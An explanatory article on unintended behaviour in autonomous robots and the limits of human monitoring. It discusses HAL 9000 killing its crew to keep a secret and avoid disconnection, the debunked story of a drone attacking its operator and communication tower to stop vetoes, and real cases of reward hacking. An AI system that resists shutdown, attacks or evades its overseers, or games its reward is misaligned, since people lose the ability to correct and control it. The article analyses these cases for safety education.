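# Unintended behaviour in autonomous robots and the need for human monitoring

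## Autonomous robots, unintended behaviour and kinds of human oversight

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses its own physical actions for some period without a person directing each one. Examples include robot vacuum cleaners, driverless cars, delivery robots and NASA's Mars rovers. These robots sometimes do things nobody wanted. In 2016, a security robot in a shopping mall ran over a child and did not stop. In 2017, a patrol robot rolled into a fountain, and in 2020 a delivery robot got stuck on a pavement and needed rescuing. *Expect the Unexpected* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2021) cites all three as signs of what happens when robots move into public places.

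Each of these incidents raises the question of whether somebody should have been watching the robot. Someone watching the delivery robot would probably have had plenty of time to send help. Someone watching the mall robot would have had to spot the child, realise that the robot was not going to stop, and halt it, perhaps within a second or two. Whether watching helps therefore depends a good deal on what the robot is doing and why.

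### Sensing, deciding and acting

Autonomous robots work in a repeating cycle. Each of the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, for example, mapped the ground in front of it with 3D vision, worked out which parts were safe to cross, computed a path over the safe ground and drove along it. It repeated these steps until it reached its destination or found no way through. Engineers wrote this procedure but did not choose every turn the rovers made around rocks.

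*Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes autonomous systems from simpler ones by how they decide what to do. An automatic machine carries out activities that its designers fixed in advance. An adaptive machine adjusts to feedback, as a car's cruise control does when the road goes uphill. An autonomous machine decides based on its current picture of the situation, and it may abandon what it was doing altogether, for instance because its sensors seem inaccurate.

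Autonomy thus moves choices from the design stage to operation. Designers can check each movement of an automatic machine before anyone switches it on, whereas with an autonomous robot they can examine the rule it will use to choose, but the many choices themselves come later. A robot that picks an action ten times a second makes 288,000 choices in an eight-hour shift.

Engineers can use a technique called model checking to compare every possible run of a program with a precise statement of what the program should do. But a robot's behaviour also depends on the physical world, which, as Fisher and colleagues explain, nobody can describe accurately in a finite model. Designers can check the robot against a simplified world, but that world will be wrong somewhere. They can also test the robot in a wide range of practical situations, though tests cover only the situations that somebody tried.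 A third option is to monitor the robot as it runs.

Certification runs into the same difficulty because it often assumes that a machine faces a finite set of hazards, which engineers can identify beforehand and which stays the same for the machine's whole life. Many of these assumptions may fail for a complex autonomous robot. Aviation usually allows at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that a robot meets this limit when nobody can list the situations it will face. Honig and Oron-Gilad conclude that better design will never remove unexpected failures entirely, because robots will work among people whose goals, abilities and preferences keep changing.

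### Five sources of unintended behaviour

Unintended behaviour is behaviour the designers did not want, whether or not the machine worked exactly as built. Engineers often define a failure as a degraded state, which fits a robot with a broken wheel better than one that correctly follows a badly chosen rule. The table lists five sources of unintended behaviour, with invented examples about a robot that carries linen around a hospital.

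| Source | What goes wrong | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Component fault | A part breaks or degrades. | A cracked distance sensor reports an empty corridor, and the robot drives into a bed. |
| Specification error | The rule, goal or score that the designers gave the robot differs from what they wanted. | The designers forbade any movement within a metre of a person, so the robot blocks a fire exit while a crowd tries to leave. |
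| Learned policy with the wrong goal | Training produced a rule for choosing actions that worked in training but aims at something else. | Every linen room in training had a blue door, and the robot now delivers sheets to an office with a blue door. |
| Unfamiliar conditions | The situation differs from those the designers built, trained or tested the robot for. | Sunlight on a newly polished floor produces the same camera image as a hole, and the robot swerves into a wall. |
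| Misunderstanding between person and machine | A person and the robot's software attach different meanings to the same signal. | A nurse waves the robot away, and its software classifies the wave as a call to come closer. |

The main reason to distinguish between the sources of unintended behaviour is that they call for different remedies. A robot can detect some component faults by itself. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a sensor that should send 20 updates a second. If the rate drops to 10, the software can flag the sensor as faulty and notify the operator or rely on other sensors. It is harder for the software to detect wrong data that arrives on time.

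A diagnostic program cannot detect a specification error, because every part is working. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) argues that much of the risk from capable machines is of this kind, where they do harm inadvertently while following people's instructions. Its example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a very intelligent machine with the harmless-sounding goal of enlarging its paperclip collection, for which theft may be the most efficient method. The same problem can arise without great intelligence, as it does with the three short rules of Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

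A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions that comes from training and is not written by hand. It can go wrong even when the designers scored the robot correctly. (If the score itself is wrong, that is a specification error.) The hospital robot was scored on reaching linen rooms, as its designers intended, but blue doors happened to predict linen rooms, so in training a policy of seeking blue doors scored as well as one of seeking linen rooms. The mistake stays hidden until the robot enters a building with different paintwork, which is an unfamiliar condition, so two sources of unintended behaviour combine here.

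People can both cause misunderstandings and help resolve them. Honig and Oron-Gilad note that bystanders can cause a robot to freeze but can also help it identify an obstacle and get past it. In one of their scenarios, an elderly shopper's robot stops recognising obstacles, and its diagnostic program finds no anomaly. One remedy they suggest is for the owner to lead the robot by the hand along a clear path.

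Deliberate manipulation is a separate problem from unintended behaviour, because an attacker who feeds a robot false signals or seizes its controls wants the behaviour that results. Computer security covers the defences against such attacks. An attack and a design mistake may look the same from outside, so an investigator has to rule out an attack first.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers classify human oversight by the person's role in the robot's cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the robot waits for a person's approval before it acts. With a human on the loop, the robot acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the robot acts with nobody approving or watching.

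The aerospace industry has a finer scale, PACT, which runs from level 0, where a person does the whole task apart from the actual operation, to level 5, full autonomy. The most important boundary for monitoring is between levels 4a and 4b. At 4a the system chooses an action and performs it if a person consents, so the human is in the loop, while at 4b it performs the action unless a person objects, so the human is on the loop. At level 5 the human is out of the loop, although at 5a the system still informs somebody afterwards.

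Levels 4a and 4b differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If the operator falls asleep, a level 4a robot does not act, while a level 4b robot carries on. Requiring approval is therefore safer wherever standing still is harmless. It is also slower, and for a car in moving traffic, waiting for permission could cause a crash. One robot can use different arrangements for different actions. For example, it might steer around furniture unsupervised but ask for approval before entering a lift with a patient inside.

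A system can fit any of these terms without giving the person real influence. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, warn that a person whose job is to approve what a computer has already worked out may supply only a "veneer of human oversight". Some organisations include people only to meet a formal requirement, in systems that were not designed to act on their judgement. According to Manheim and Homewood, keeping a human in the loop can work well, but it requires deliberate design and a substantive argument that the particular arrangement is effective.

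They also insist on distinguishing monitoring from control, which regulations tend to combine under the word "oversight". They use a definition of control from the literature on company boards: "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". A guard who watches a robot on a screen but cannot stop it has monitoring without control, while an emergency stop button in an empty room provides control without monitoring. Continuous monitoring requires both, because a person watches one or more robots the whole time they operate and must be ready to intervene.

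### What a monitor needs

A person watching a robot can prevent harm only if they notice that something is going wrong, understand it well enough to choose a useful response, and have enough time to act.

Noticing unintended behaviour depends on the information the human monitor receives. A driver judges speed better with a speedometer than by eye, and a remote operator sees only what the robot's cameras and instruments send. Noticing also depends on attention, which tends to drift when a machine usually works.

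People take understanding for granted more easily than the other conditions for oversight. Manheim and Homewood argue that an overseer generally needs to know a system's inputs and outputs, how its parts interact and how it responds to different kinds of change. Someone without this knowledge may fail to recognise a failure, or may respond in a way that makes it worse. For example, it would be wrong to stop a misbehaving robot while it is blocking a fire exit, even though stopping it is the natural response.

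The condition about time can be written as an inequality:

*time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is done*

The time to act must include the machine's response, such as braking. Suppose a robot is travelling at 1.5 metres per second when a child steps out two metres ahead. The robot will reach the child in 1.33 seconds. A remote monitor might need half a second to see the child, half a second to realise that the robot is not slowing, and half a second to press a button and bring it to a halt. The robot then stops after 1.5 seconds, which is too late. At half the speed, the same monitor would have more than a second to spare. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a lower speed limit can improve safety more than a more alert monitor.

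The controls of some machines, such as a fuel injector pump, work too quickly for anyone to supervise, so engineers define the permitted limits beforehand and build them in. Manheim and Homewood note that this suffices without human oversight only if the engineers have formally described every relevant situation. Such a description is feasible for a pump, but much less so for a robot on a pavement.

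### Wiener and Samuel, 1960

Two pioneers of computing argued over most of this in the journal *Science* when there were still few robots. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked a popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore interfere with it whenever they like.

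Wiener's argument starts from speed. A machine can outpace a person without being more intelligent, and its operators may not understand what it did until long after it has finished, when their criticism is useless. He compared this to driving a car, which may already have hit a wall by the time the driver reacts and stops it.

An off switch is not enough, because the operator also has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the problem to ataxia, a disorder in which a patient's muscles may be healthy but send back no information about the body's position, so the patient cannot stand. Similarly, an operator who cannot keep up with a machine's data may not know when to turn the machine off until it is too late.

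Even a slow machine can be dangerous, because the risk depends on how quickly damage builds up compared with how quickly somebody finds out. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere effectively once a machine has started, they had better be sure beforehand that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

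One of Wiener's examples was a program that learned to play checkers and could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written such a program, replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his reply. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in, and that any intentions it seems to have are those of its programmer, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* gives a version of the passage that includes the pointed aside "Wiener to the contrary".

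Samuel was right about where a machine's behaviour comes from, and this is useful in practice because investigators can examine the rules, the training and the people who chose them instead of blaming a robot's bad character. He held this view for decades, and in comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) still judged the fears largely unjustified and objected to "flaying the computer for man's failings".

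But a programmer can cause a behaviour without foreseeing it, as Samuel's own program shows. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reports that Samuel supplied one routine for remembering past positions and their outcomes and another for improving the way the program appraised positions. He did not supply the moves, and the program consistently beat him. Samuel explained that its memory, accuracy and speed let it complete in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. This accounts for the program's wins without supposing that it had a will of its own. It also supports the premise Wiener needed, since nobody can check years of analysis in the few seconds before the next move.

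Wiener, then, had the stronger argument about monitoring, but his remedy is less complete than his diagnosis. Getting the purpose right at the start deals with specification errors, but a robot with the correct purpose can still have a cracked sensor or meet a floor unlike any its designers tested. The psychologist Ulric Neisser made a related point in Burck's article: people expect a human decision maker to do the right thing even in unexpected circumstances, but a computer could be counted on only in situations its programmer had anticipated. An imperfect purpose is often tolerable when damage builds slowly, because someone can notice the problem in time, as the owner of the bottle factory could have done by checking the warehouse once a month.

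## Three fictional cases: Runaround, HAL 9000 and the rogue drone story

In *Runaround*, Isaac Asimov (1942) imagined a robot that starts out in perfect working order and follows its rules but still fails at a simple errand. Two engineers, Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan, have come to Mercury to inspect an abandoned mining station. The photocells that protect the station from the sun are failing, and the men need selenium to repair them. Donovan sends their robot, Speedy, to a selenium pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later it has not come back, and Donovan's plot of its radio signal shows it circling the pool.

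Speedy's brain contains the Three Laws of Robotics, which Asimov stated explicitly for the first time in this story. In paraphrase, they are:

1. A robot may not injure a person, or let a person come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

### Why Speedy goes round in circles

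Powell explains that each law sets up a "potential" in the robot's brain, a push that can be strong or weak. The laws are therefore not a strict ranking, in which obedience would outrank self-preservation and Speedy would fetch the selenium whatever the danger. Speedy's makers had strengthened the Third Law because the robot was as expensive as a battleship. Donovan thought the job was routine and gave his order casually, so the Second Law acted only weakly. Near the pool, volcanic carbon monoxide could corrode the iron in Speedy's body, and the danger grew as the robot came closer.

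```
          order to fetch selenium        self-preservation
               (Second Law)                 (Third Law)
  POOL   <------------------------ SPEEDY ------------------------>   SAFETY
```

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the order pulls Speedy towards the pool with a constant strength of 6, while the danger pushes it away with a strength of 10 at the pool and 2 less for every mile away from it. At *r* miles the push is 10 − 2*r*, which equals the pull at two miles. Speedy retreats at one mile, where the push is 8, and advances at three miles, where it is 4. Both forces act along the line between the robot and the pool, so neither stops it from moving sideways, and it keeps circling at the same distance.

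With these numbers, the casual order and the strengthened law would each have been harmless alone. An emphatic order of strength 12 would have outweighed the push away from danger all the way to the pool. If the makers had left the Third Law at half the strength, the push would never have exceeded 5, and Donovan's casual order would have been enough. Engineers who tested the cautious robot with firm orders, or an ordinary robot with casual ones, would have found nothing wrong.

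The men first try to drive Speedy out of its circle by increasing the danger. They have two older robots throw jars of oxalic acid, which gives off carbon monoxide when heated. Speedy backs away from the pool but drifts back as the gas disperses. In the invented numbers, the acid might add 2 to the push and temporarily move the balance point from two miles to three. Powell realises that working with these two laws can only shift that point, so he walks out into the sunlight, where his suit will protect him for about twenty minutes, and calls for help. The First Law overrides the other two, and Speedy carries him to safety. Donovan then sends it to a different pool with orders to get the selenium at all costs, and it returns in 42 minutes.

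Speedy circles because of a specification error that unfamiliar conditions exposed. The written laws rank obedience above self-preservation, but Speedy's makers built it to weigh one against the other, so the two can tie. They had a sensible reason for using weights. A strict ranking would have prevented the tie, but it would also have let any careless request send a very expensive robot to its destruction.

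Powell expected the station to last another three or four days, so the men had far more time than most people who monitor robots, but they lacked control and understanding. Donovan could track Speedy's position, but the men could speak by radio only within two miles. They then lost hours using the acid because they had misjudged how the robot would respond.

Asimov also included robots that cannot act without human supervision. The older robots at the station will not move unless a person rides on their shoulders, a restriction their makers apparently hoped would reassure a nervous public. They can therefore go only where a rider can survive. At four miles an hour, they would need half an hour to reach a pool two miles away, but the riders' suits last only twenty minutes.

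### HAL 9000's conflicting orders

HAL 9000 is a computer that senses and acts through the spacecraft *Discovery* rather than a body of its own. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the companion to Stanley Kubrick's film, HAL controls much of the ship, including its airlocks and the machinery that keeps three of the five crew members in hibernation. The other two, David Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake.

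HAL predicts that a unit in the ship's antenna will fail, but the crew test the unit and find nothing wrong. Mission Control consults two identical computers on Earth, concludes that the fault is in HAL's prediction circuits, and starts to give instructions for disconnecting HAL. The antenna swings away from Earth before the message is complete. Poole goes outside to fetch the unit, and a space pod under HAL's control hits and kills him. When Bowman begins to wake the three hibernating crew members, HAL opens the airlock doors. All three die, but Bowman survives and disconnects HAL.

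Clarke explained HAL's behaviour most fully in the sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982). HAL's designers had built it to process and report information truthfully, but officials ordered it to conceal the mission's purpose from Bowman and Poole. Although each instruction made sense by itself, any direct question about the mission would force HAL to either lie or reveal the secret. HAL had no middle position like the distance at which Speedy's two laws balanced, but killing the crew would prevent such questions.

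The threat of disconnection made matters worse. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2020) considers a defence of duress for HAL. In the novel, HAL expected disconnection to plunge it into an "unimaginable state of unconsciousness", and it may not have known that the process was reversible. It may also have believed that the mission would fail without it. In either case, HAL took the off switch into account when it chose what to do.

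The crew's monitoring was useful, because the bench test and the computers on Earth both gave correct warnings. But Bowman and Poole were inclined to trust HAL's record. When the antenna failed as HAL had predicted, they took this as proof that it had been right, and apologised. HAL had told Bowman that it was incapable of making an error. Dennett finds this the weakest point in Clarke's narrative, since a computer that relies on heuristics, or problem-solving shortcuts, must sometimes be wrong. He quotes Alan Turing's 1946 remark that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent.

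The off switch gave the crew less protection than it seemed to. Bowman did shut HAL down, but only after four of the five crew members were dead. He had threatened twice to use the switch, which gave HAL time to respond. HAL could also act faster than Bowman could get help, because waking a crew member took about ten minutes and the person would then need at least a day to regain enough strength to move around unaided. Bowman also did not know about HAL's conflicting orders, because they involved a secret that HAL was keeping from the people who were supposed to supervise it.

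### The drone that attacked its operator

In 2023 a story much like these circulated as news. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke about autonomous weapons at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference on air combat, held in London on 23 and 24 May. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023), written for the society, described the talk under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?", a reference to the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films.

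In the rogue drone story, a simulated drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision on each attack. The drone earned points for destroying sites. Because the operator sometimes refused permission, the drone killed the operator. After the trainers deducted points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

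Other outlets repeated the story as fact. Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue* described the events as a test. On 2 June the society added a notice to its website, where Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reports that he also said the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. An Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, also denied that any such simulation took place. On the same day as the society's correction, an Instagram video presented the story as true. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, traced the video's claims to the conference and rated them false.

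Stefanek suggested that people had taken Hamilton's comments out of context. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the words Robinson and Bridgewater quoted, which included "We were training it in simulation". It seems more likely that Hamilton told a hypothetical story as though it had happened, and that reporters believed him because he was in charge of testing AI. Full Fact could not check every simulation the Air Force or its partners had run, but no evidence for the story remained once Hamilton withdrew his account.

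The story also has a gap in its logic. If the drone needed a "yes" before each attack, killing the operator would have left it with no approvals and therefore no points. Killing the operator could have raised its score only if it was free to attack unless somebody objected, which is level 4b on the PACT scale, not 4a. It must also have been able to fire at the operator and the tower without permission. And a learning program can learn that destroying a tower raises its score only if its simulation contains a tower it can destroy.

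The underlying worry is still reasonable. Suppose each missile site is worth 10 points and the operator forbids three attacks out of ten. An obedient drone earns 70 points, while an unsupervised one would earn 100, so the scoring favours anything that stops the operator from objecting. Penalising one way of stopping the operator leaves other ways available. Real learning systems have exploited badly designed scores, though with less dramatic results.

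### Rebellion or error?

Fiction can show that sensible rules may conflict, because one well-described situation is enough to prove this. Readers can check Powell's reasoning about the two forces, and it holds even if nobody ever builds a robot like Speedy. Hamilton's drone story can serve the same purpose as long as nobody mistakes it for a test result.

But fiction cannot show how often such conflicts occur in real machines, or in which ones. Writers choose the rules and circumstances to produce a good plot, and Asimov needed a strengthened law, a careless order and a gas leak to get Speedy stuck. *Beyond Asimov* (Murphy and Woods, 2009) points out that he used his laws as a literary device.

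Critics can also object that these stories encourage people to see rebellion where the usual cause is error. Dennett kept a 1981 newspaper clipping headlined "Robot killed repairman, Japan reports". At a Kawasaki factory in Akashi, a malfunctioning robotic arm had pushed a repairman against another machine, which crushed him. He had not followed the instructions for shutting down the arm before entering its workspace. Dennett observes that machines kill workers somewhere every day, and this death made the news in Philadelphia only because the public imagined that a robot might have a mind and evil intentions.

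The objection is right about the public's reaction but less fair to the stories. Speedy does not rebel, and HAL's violence begins with contradictory instructions. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) used a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, to label the reasons for bad decisions by robots and AI systems in 783 works. The most common were misinterpreted directives (14.8%), utilitarian calculation (14.6%), conflicting goals (11.9%) and questionable risk assessment (11.3%). Self-preservation accounted for 5.1% and strategic advantage for 0.3%. These figures are rough, because the model relied on what it had learned about the stories in training, but they suggest that even fictional machines go wrong mainly through mistakes and conflicts.

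None of the ten most common labels covers a broken part or a person skipping a step in a procedure, both of which contributed to the death in Akashi. Someone who has learned about robots from novels may therefore watch for signs of hostility, although a gate that cuts the power as soon as it opens would do more good.

### Murphy and Woods's alternative laws

Robin Murphy, a specialist in rescue robots, and David Woods, an expert on automation safety, had a different objection to Asimov's laws, which leave most of the responsibility for safety with the robot. They argued that this neglects "operational morality", the connection between what a robot does and the decisions of the people who design, buy, deploy and handle it. In *Beyond Asimov* (2009), a post for the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR), Murphy explained that a rescue robot has people both behind it and in front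 of it.

They proposed three alternative laws, which can be paraphrased as follows:

1. People may not deploy a robot unless the whole system of people and robot meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to people in a way that suits their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it can transfer control smoothly and does not break the other two laws.

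Under these laws, the humans are to blame in *Runaround*. Donovan calls it criminal that their employer sent them to Mercury with only one robot, and nobody had surveyed the pool for gas. In HAL's case, the laws would have required the officials to resolve the conflicting orders before launch. They would also have required HAL to treat Bowman as the ship's commander and give him manual control of the hibernation equipment when he asked for it. HAL gave way only after Bowman threatened to disconnect it.

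Smooth transfer of control is probably the most useful of these ideas for monitoring, because it lets a person continue the task safely, whereas an off switch only stops the robot. The robot must hand over early enough and give the person the information they need. Speedy could have reported that its order conflicted with its caution, and a firmer order would then have resolved the conflict in minutes, provided Speedy was within radio range.

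According to IEEE Computer Society's *Bridging the Ethical Gap* (2016), both Asimov's laws and the alternatives assume that a robot can make moral decisions. This criticism applies only partly to Murphy and Woods, because their law on deployment applies to people rather than robots. It applies more strongly to their requirement that a robot respond to people according to their roles. A delivery robot might have to decide whether a stranger who shouts "stop" is a prankster or someone who has seen a child in its path, and the law does not explain how. Stopping for everybody is probably the best policy for a delivery robot, but it would be a poor one for a rescue robot in a crowd.

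### Testing a language model on science fiction

In a 2009 press release about the alternative laws, *Want responsible robotics?*, Ohio State University said the day when humans might teach robots a moral code was far off. By 2025, people could ask a language model what a robot ought to do, and Sermanet and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and Princeton University, used science fiction to test the answers.

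They asked a language model to list works in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision, and it listed 824 films, television series, novels and scientific books. For each important moment, the model described the situation, the machine's decision and some better and worse alternatives. The full collection contains 9,056 questions and 53,384 answers. The main test used 51 questions from six works, including *Runaround* and *2001*. In one question, a ship's computer has killed an astronaut, and a surviving colleague asks it to open the doors. The possible answers range from letting the colleague in to refusing and cutting off all communication.

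Three people judged whether each answer was desirable, and the researchers compared these judgements with those of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The main results cover the 189 answers on which all three people agreed. The researchers also gave the model various "constitutions", or lists of rules, and asked whether each answer broke them. In an adversarial version of the test, they told the model to reverse its understanding of good and bad.

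| What produced the decision | Agreement with people, normal test | Agreement with people, adversarial test |
|---|---|---|
| The machines in the original fiction | 21.2% | 21.2% |
| Random choice | 52.4% | 51.3% |
| Model without a constitution | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| Model with Asimov's Three Laws | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Model with the Three Laws after one automatic revision | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| Model with 128 generated rules after ten automatic revisions | 91.5% | 92.3% |

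Asimov's laws did well, even though he designed them to cause trouble. One round of revision improved their score on the normal test but made them much less reliable on the adversarial one. No constitution in the table had the best score on both. The advantage of having a constitution may be smaller than it looks, because without one the model had to decide whether an answer was desirable, which is a vaguer question than whether it breaks a written rule.

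Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that three people are a small sample of human values, that the model already knew the stories, and that fiction may draw attention away from the more mundane problems of real robots. Restricting the main results to unanimous answers also removed many of the difficult cases. The model only judged written options and did not have to recognise a dangerous situation through a camera or choose an action before a deadline, as later tests of robots run by language models require.

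The researchers went further in discussing Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, arguing that an AI with broad abilities would probably have enough common sense to avoid such a crude misunderstanding of its instructions. Their results suggest that a language model can recognise such a misunderstanding when it reads about one. But the drone in Hamilton's story could have acted as it did without misunderstanding anything, because a system could correctly classify killing its operator as undesirable and still do it if its training had rewarded that behaviour.

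Sermanet and colleagues do not want anyone to use their constitutions without extensive human review. Reviewing the constitution with the best average score would take considerable work, since it is 309,457 characters long, about the length of a short novel.

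## Robots that learned the wrong task

Hamilton's drone never existed, but real learning programs have earned high scores without doing what their designers wanted. Three well-known robot cases, from 1998 and 2017, happened in simulation, where a program calculates how a robot and the objects around it would move. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found related failures in physical robots.

### How reinforcement learning works

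Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error. At each step, the robot's software receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and its policy selects an action. The action leads to a new state and a reward, a number designers use to score the robot's performance. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the return, which is the total reward over time.

Designers usually make later rewards count for less. With a discount of 0.99, written γ (gamma), each step of delay takes 1% off a reward's value:

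*return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …*

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 20 for reaching its goal and nothing for anything else. Once it reaches the goal by chance, the training program can record that a position one step away is worth 20. Each further step multiplies the value by 0.99, so a position two steps away is worth 19.8 and one 30 steps away about 14.9. As these estimates spread backwards from the goal, the robot learns the route without anyone describing it.

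However, every estimate stays at zero until the robot first reaches the goal by accident. A robot moving at random is very unlikely to ride a bicycle for a kilometre or stack one brick on another. Designers often add smaller rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping. This can speed up learning a great deal, but it can also change which behaviour earns the most reward.

Reward exploitation, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, occurs when a robot earns reward without doing what its designers intended. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) gathered around 60 examples from robots, games and other learning systems. They attribute the problem to errors in how designers specified the task rather than to the learning algorithm. They expect better algorithms to make it worse, because a strong algorithm can find loopholes that a weak one would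 miss.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) describe an early example in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their program had to keep a simulated bicycle upright and steer it to a goal 1,000 metres away. In the first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the bicycle circled near its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward on the half of each circle that approached the goal and received no penalty on the other half.

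A simplified version shows why circling can be the best policy under such a reward. A robot starts 30 steps from its goal. It earns 1 for each step closer, loses nothing for each step away, and earns 20 on arrival, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step.

If the robot goes straight to the goal, its 30 progress rewards are worth 26.0 after discounting and the goal is worth 14.9, for a return of about 41. If it instead goes 10 steps closer, then 10 steps back, and repeats this forever, the first loop is worth 9.56 and each later loop is worth 0.99²⁰ = 0.818 times the one before. The return is then 9.56 / (1 − 0.818), or about 52.5, so the robot earns more by looping forever than by going to the goal.

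The robot can get an even higher return, about 62.5, by stopping one step short of the goal and stepping back and forth there. More training would not help, because the robot would already have found the best available policy. A designer who saw this behaviour might mistakenly think the robot had almost learned the task and just needed more training.

A larger reward at the goal could solve the problem. A reward of 49 would be enough in this example, but with a discount factor of 0.999 it would need to be about 499. A designer who had not noticed the loop would have no reason to choose either number.

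### A shaping reward that does not pay for loops

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a general repair. The designer first gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which is higher in more promising states. When the robot moves from state *s* to state *s*′, the shaping reward is:

*F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)*

Without discounting, this works like height on a hill. The robot gains reward as it climbs and loses it on the way down, so travelling in a loop earns it nothing overall.

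Discounting makes the sum slightly more complicated. Let the potential in the example be minus the distance to the goal, so that it is −30 at the start and 0 at the goal. The shaping rewards along any route then add up to:

*(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … = −Φ₀*

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so these cancel and leave only −Φ₀, which is 30 here. The robot therefore collects 30 in shaping rewards whether it goes to the goal, circles or dithers, and the reward for arriving determines which route earns more.

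| Route | Return when only steps closer count | Return with the potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 41.0 | 44.9 |
| 10 steps closer and 10 back, forever | 52.5 | 30.0 |
| Back and forth one step from the goal, forever | 62.5 | 30.0 |

The shaping reward still helps the robot learn, because it arrives immediately. At the starting point, the robot receives a reward of 1.29 for a step closer to the goal and −0.69 for a step away, so it gets useful information long before it first reaches the goal.

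Klassen shows that the formula changes every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount. It therefore preserves the ranking of all policies, including suboptimal ones. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any shaping reward without this form will make the wrong policy the best one in some environment.

The guarantee covers only the rewards that designers add as guidance. If the original reward is wrong, the formula preserves that mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing the task. If triggering that sensor earns the robot its 20 points, no choice of potential will make the robot complete the task.

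### The arm that flipped the block

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 7.5 seconds. When they rewarded only a finished stack, the arm did not learn the task, so they added rewards for intermediate stages. Reaching the brick earned a reward of 0.125, grasping it 0.25 and stacking it 1.

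Researchers were training a robot arm to grasp a brick. Their program counted the brick as grasped when it was at least 3 centimetres above the table, which they reasoned was possible only if the arm was holding it. But at one stage they calculated the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to get the reward for grasping by flipping the brick over.

Krakovna and colleagues describe the reward as depending on the height of the brick's bottom face, which ends up on top when the brick is upside down. According to a correction in the discussion of *Specification gaming* on the forum LessWrong, the arm received a fixed reward once this face was above 3 centimetres. This explains why flipping the brick was enough. If the reward had kept growing with height, the arm could have received more by lifting the brick as well.

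Popov and colleagues ran into other problems with the same set of rewards. In one version, the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. In another, it learned a grip unsuitable for stacking. After they corrected the rewards, the best policies completed the full task in 95.5% of 1,000 attempts from random starting positions.

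They also found a way to train the arm without intermediate rewards, using only a reward for the completed stack. They began each practice attempt at a random point along a successful movement, sometimes with the brick already in the gripper, so the arm often came close enough to finish by chance and earn the reward. This avoids several opportunities for error, but it requires a person or an existing policy that can already demonstrate the task.

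### The gripper that fooled its evaluators

People can often recognise a good grasp without being able to define one in code. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore let human judgement supply the reward. Their method repeats three steps:

1. The simulated robot practises, and the program picks pairs of video clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long.
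2. A person chooses the better clip in each pair, or marks them as equal or impossible to compare.
3. A second learning program, the reward model, adjusts its scores to match the person's choices, and the robot trains to maximise those scores.

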